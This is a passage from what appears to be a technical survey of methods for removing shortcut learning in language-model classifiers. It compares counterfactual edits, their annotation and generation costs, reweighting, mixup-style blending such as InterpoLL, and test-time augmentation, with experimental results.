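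In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) used the same kind of analysis on models that detect toxic language. They recommend giving particular attention to the first two layers and the attention heads, and checking the result with several measures of bias. Retraining only the classification layer would leave these components unchanged.

Removing every trace of a shortcut can also discard useful information. A coreference system should ignore the gender that people associate with secretaries, but it still needs to recognise that "she" probably does not refer to "Mr Smith". Mendelson and Belinkov make a similar point about negation. A word such as "not" is by itself a poor reason to predict a contradiction, but a model that could no longer detect it would misunderstand many sentences.

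## What does augmentation cost, and when do other methods do better?

Augmenting data by swapping an attribute first requires a list of the ways the shortcut can appear. For gender, this meant word pairs and thousands of first names, and Spanish also required a parser and an inflection model. Label-flipping edits don't need this list, but each one takes more work, and someone has to check the new label.

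The added training time depends on how many examples augmentation adds. The 405 inverted pairs that Min and colleagues used increased the size of MNLI by about 0.1%, whereas gender swapping doubles a corpus and roughly doubles the time for each pass through it.

### The price of a human edit

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per label check, and spent $10,778.14 in all. The finished datasets contain 11,504 revised reviews and sentence pairs, at an average cost of about $0.94 each. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence. The total covers only payments to workers, not the four weeks the researchers spent inspecting the revised reviews.

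Researchers disagree about whether an edit is cheaper than a new example. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question. They did not know what the original BoolQ questions had cost, so they assumed $0.60 for a new one. At those prices, a budget for 1,500 new questions buys 3,000 questions in groups of one original and three edits. They estimate that training on the larger set would be about 10% more effective on a test of slightly changed questions and 5% more effective on questions from another dataset. The advantage was almost as large when an edit cost 60% as much as a new question, but largely disappeared when the two cost the same.

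Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, found no such time saving. Professional annotators wrote hypotheses for natural language inference, starting from an empty box, an editable copy of the premise, or an editable similar sentence found by a search program. All three methods took three to four minutes per prompt, usually for three hypotheses.

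The findings that Joshi and He present as a conflict come from different tasks. Editing a BoolQ question saves a worker from thinking of a new question about a passage. A hypothesis written from scratch averaged only about ten words, so there was less work to save. Bowman's annotators also had no finished hypothesis to edit. Neither study compared actual prices for the two kinds of work, because Khashabi and colleagues assumed one of their prices and Bowman and colleagues reported only time.

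When annotators wrote hypotheses by editing a copy of the premise, the association between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, whereas the edits collected by Kaushik and colleagues had strengthened it. But models trained on hypotheses edited from the premise did no better on eight other language tasks than models trained on hypotheses written from scratch.

### Cheap edits and expensive checks

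Language models have made the edits themselves much cheaper. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, spent about $427 on 10,000 edited charts, or 4.3 cents each. They gave GPT-5 the code that draws a chart and asked it to change only what determines the answer to a question, such as the height of one bar. A smaller model then rated how similar each pair of charts looked, and the researchers discarded the 60% with the subtlest differences, which raised the cost to about 11 cents per pair kept.

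Training on the remaining 4,000 pairs raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model that reads images and text, from 61.4% to 68.9% on a test of real charts. Ordinary fine-tuning on 300,000 questions gave 67.4%. The edits may not account for the whole gain, because the training method also differed. It taught the model to prefer each chart's answer to that of its edited version. Charts are also unusually easy to edit precisely, since a program draws them from code.

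Running an open model locally can cost less still. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) puts the cost of generating text edits at about $540 with Google's Gemini and under $5 in computing time with models run on the researchers' own cluster. Those edits were meant to explain a model's predictions, but edits for training would have to be generated in the same kind of way.

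Checking the labels can now cost more than writing the examples. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that labels from three crowd workers cost £0.41 per example. At that rate, checking 10,000 edits would cost £4,100, many times what Bao and colleagues paid to generate theirs. The same paper estimates about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro and at most $0.0025 for a self-hosted model. But the cheapest check is of little use if the checking model makes the same mistakes as the generator.

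Careless work raises the cost further. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), 41 crowd workers had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the answers of 23 workers but still had to pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

### When reweighting is enough

Reweighting takes almost no extra work if the shortcut is known and every training example is labelled for it. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) analyse when counterfactual edits are still worthwhile in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. Their main example is diagnosing patients from hospital notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain doctors, so a doctor's writing style can become a shortcut.

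The usual weights, P(label) / P(label | attribute), make a few minority examples count for a great deal, so the result depends heavily on which ones happen to be in the data. With N training examples, the main term in the bound on the resulting error is

√(2d log(1/δ) / N)

where δ is the probability that the bound fails and d is the average squared weight. (The paper's printed definition of d has the ratio the wrong way up for the bound it borrows.) If both labels and both shortcut values are equally common, and the shortcut is right in a share p of the examples, then

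d = 1 / (4p(1 − p))

With no correlation, d is 1. It rises to 5.3 when the shortcut is right 95% of the time, 25 at 99% and 250 at 99.9%. At 99.9%, reweighting needs about 250 times as many examples to get the same guarantee from this term as it would without the correlation.

For augmentation, the corresponding term is √(log(1/δ) / N), which does not contain d. Instead, the bound has a penalty for how much the edited notes differ from what the other doctors would have written, similar to the one Nakada and colleagues derived for synthetic examples. Edits therefore help most when minority examples are very rare and the editor is good. The image experiments fit this pattern. Group DRO beat the generators on the original Waterbirds but did far worse than them when only 0.1% of the images were minority examples. This comparison of bounds is between guarantees, though, and actual errors may be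 much smaller.

In their main medical experiment, Feder and colleagues edited vectors that represent notes rather than the text itself. They looked for two patients, say Ann and Ben, with similar medications and test results who had the same doctor at first but different doctors when they left the hospital. They subtracted the vector for Ben's early note from the vector for his discharge summary, then added the difference to the vector for Ann's early note. The result estimates the summary that Ben's second doctor would have written about Ann, assuming that the doctor's effect on the notes would have been the same for both patients.

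Augmentation raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 on notes from other hospitals, compared with ordinary training. Reweighting helped less, and asking a language model for additional notes without matching patients helped least. None of the methods designed for new hospitals improved results on notes from the original hospital.

A second experiment used restaurant reviews in which mentioning the food was correlated with the rating. When this correlation changed in the test data, accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 68% with reweighting and 75% after a language model rewrote each review in the style of matched examples. Freely generated reviews reduced accuracy to 62%, below ordinary training, so the source of the edits mattered more than the extra data.

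Augmentation also tolerated fairly poor edits in a simulation. When the correlation was strong, it still beat reweighting after the researchers weakened the edits to move the shortcut only about a fifth of the way to its new value. But these edits still moved the right feature in the right direction on average, so their weakness was a much milder fault than a wrong label or a new shortcut.

### Blending examples instead of writing them

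Another group of methods makes new training points by averaging existing ones. The best-known, mixup, blends two randomly chosen examples and their labels, so a blend of 70% of an entailment example and 30% of a contradiction example has a label in the same proportions. A later method, LISA, blends examples that have the same label but come from different groups, or examples that have different labels but come from the same group. These pairings resemble attribute swaps and label-flipping edits, respectively, but LISA needs group labels to find them.

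InterpoLL, the method of Korakakis and colleagues, does not need group labels. It works as follows:

1. A small model, TinyBERT, trains on the data in the ordinary way. The examples it gets wrong count as minority examples and the rest as majority examples.
2. For each majority example in a batch, the program picks a random minority example with the same label.
3. The main model's encoder computes a representation of both, and the program draws a number λ between 0 and 0.5.
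4. The program replaces the majority example's representation with (1 − λ) times its own plus λ times the minority example's.
5. The classification layer predicts the label from this blend, and the resulting loss updates the whole model. Minority examples go through unchanged.

Suppose an encoder represents a landbird on land as (1, 1) and a landbird on water as (1, −1), where the first number stands for the bird and the second for the background. With λ = 0.25, its average value, the blend is (1, 0.5), which keeps the full bird signal but halves the background signal. Larger values of λ would weaken the shortcut further, but in the experiments they also made it harder for the model to fit majority examples.

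These are the results for BERT, with accuracy in per cent. The last column shows accuracy on minority groups in CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | CivilComments, minority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 84.9 | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| Mixup | 84.7 | 69.3 | 66.9 |
| LISA | 84.5 | 72.2 | 70.7 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 73.9 |

InterpoLL took five hours to train on MNLI, compared with four for ERM and 39 for CNC, the slowest method tested. It can also identify minority examples without the small model, by using BERT's own mistakes after two passes through the data. Accuracy on HANS was 75.3% with this approach.

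Korakakis and colleagues did not compare InterpoLL with rule-written or generated examples, so these results do not show that blending works better than augmentation. Wu, Gardner and colleagues used generated and filtered pairs to raise BERT's accuracy on HANS by 13.3 points, close to InterpoLL's gain of 13.2, but the comparison is rough because the starting points differed.

InterpoLL also depends on the minority examples already in the data. It can spread their features more widely, but it can't supply a construction that never occurs. The small model may also get mislabelled examples wrong and treat them as minority examples. When the researchers tested this by corrupting 5% of the training labels, accuracy on MNLI fell to 64.8% with InterpoLL and 41.8% with ERM. Both drops are surprisingly large for so few wrong labels, so InterpoLL's apparent advantage needs confirmation.

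### Editing inputs when the model is in use

Someone who uses a trained model may not have access to its training data or weights. For such cases, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) proposes editing each input before the model classifies it. A second model writes one version of the input for each value of the shortcut, and the method averages the classifier's predictions across these versions.

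Suppose a classifier learns to distinguish paralegals from attorneys using biographies in which 95% of the paralegals are women and 95% of the attorneys are men. If the job description in a new biography implies a 70% chance that the person is a paralegal, an ideal model of the biased training data would multiply the odds by 19 for a woman and divide them by 19 for a man, giving probabilities of 98% and 11%. Averaging the two gives 54%, which no longer depends on the person's gender but is too close to 50%, given that the job description implies 70%.

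The ideal weights are the probabilities of each gender given the job description, according to the training data. Here they are 68% for a woman and 32% for a man, and the weighted average is exactly 70%. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text, and use equal weights if simple checks suggest the estimates are unreliable. They prove that, under their assumptions, equal weights still rank the inputs in the best possible order, even though the resulting probabilities are inaccurate.

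They tested the method on six open language models with up to 12 billion parameters. One task used these biographies, and in the other the model judged solutions to maths problems. The shortcut in the maths task was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In both tasks, the shortcut was strong in training and reversed in the test. During fine-tuning, some models learned to predict the whole text and others only the label. The table compares test-time augmentation with training on balanced data. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

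| Task and fine-tuning | AUC, untreated | AUC, test-time edits | AUC, balanced training | Accuracy, test-time edits | Accuracy, balanced training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biographies, whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 84.8% | 85.5% |
| Biographies, label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| Maths, whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 59.7% | 57.1% |
| Maths, label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 52.1% | 71.5% |

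The balanced biographies included gender-swapped copies, so the first two rows are close to a direct comparison of editing at test time and editing before training. Their results are nearly identical. In the last row, test-time edits removed the shortcut but left accuracy close to guessing. The model had probably learned less about checking solutions because it could usually rely on the user's opinion. Averaging its predictions can't add that missing skill, whereas balanced training encouraged the model to learn it.

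Removing a shortcut also lowers performance when the shortcut still works. On maths tests where the user's opinion was as reliable as in training, the untreated models had an AUC of about 0.96, and test-time edits lowered it to between 0.68 and 0.73. Balanced training also removed most of the shortcut's benefit.

The editing itself needs care. For the biographies, Claude Opus changed the names, pronouns and other signs of gender, Claude Sonnet judged each rewrite, and a program ran five further checks. The researchers left out paralegal biographies that the editor could not rewrite successfully, but a real service could not leave out its users' inputs. A developer pays for training edits only once but for test-time edits with every new input. At 4.3 cents an edit, editing each of 10,000 inputs once would cost as much as the whole set of edited charts.

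### What each method requires

The choice of method depends on what is known about the shortcut, whether real minority examples exist and whether the model can still be trained. The table includes last-layer retraining, which takes little compute but can only use features that the encoder already represents.

| Method | Needs to know | Needs to make | Can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Group of every training example | Nothing | A known shortcut, given enough minority examples |
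| Last-layer retraining | Groups in a small extra dataset | A new classification layer | A layer that gives the shortcut too much weight |
| Attribute swaps | The shortcut and how it appears | Edited copies with the same label | A known shortcut, even without real minority examples |
| Label-flipping edits | What decides the label | Edited copies with checked labels | Unidentified shortcuts, if the edits cover most core features |
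| Mixup | Nothing about the shortcut | Blends of random examples | Some reliance on shortcuts, without targeting any |
| LISA | Group of every training example | Blends of selected examples | A known shortcut, given some minority examples |
| InterpoLL | Nothing about the shortcut | Blends and, usually, a small second model | Shortcuts that the small model also learns, given some exceptions |
| Test-time augmentation | The shortcut and its possible values | Edits of every new input | A known shortcut in a finished model that has also learned the core feature |
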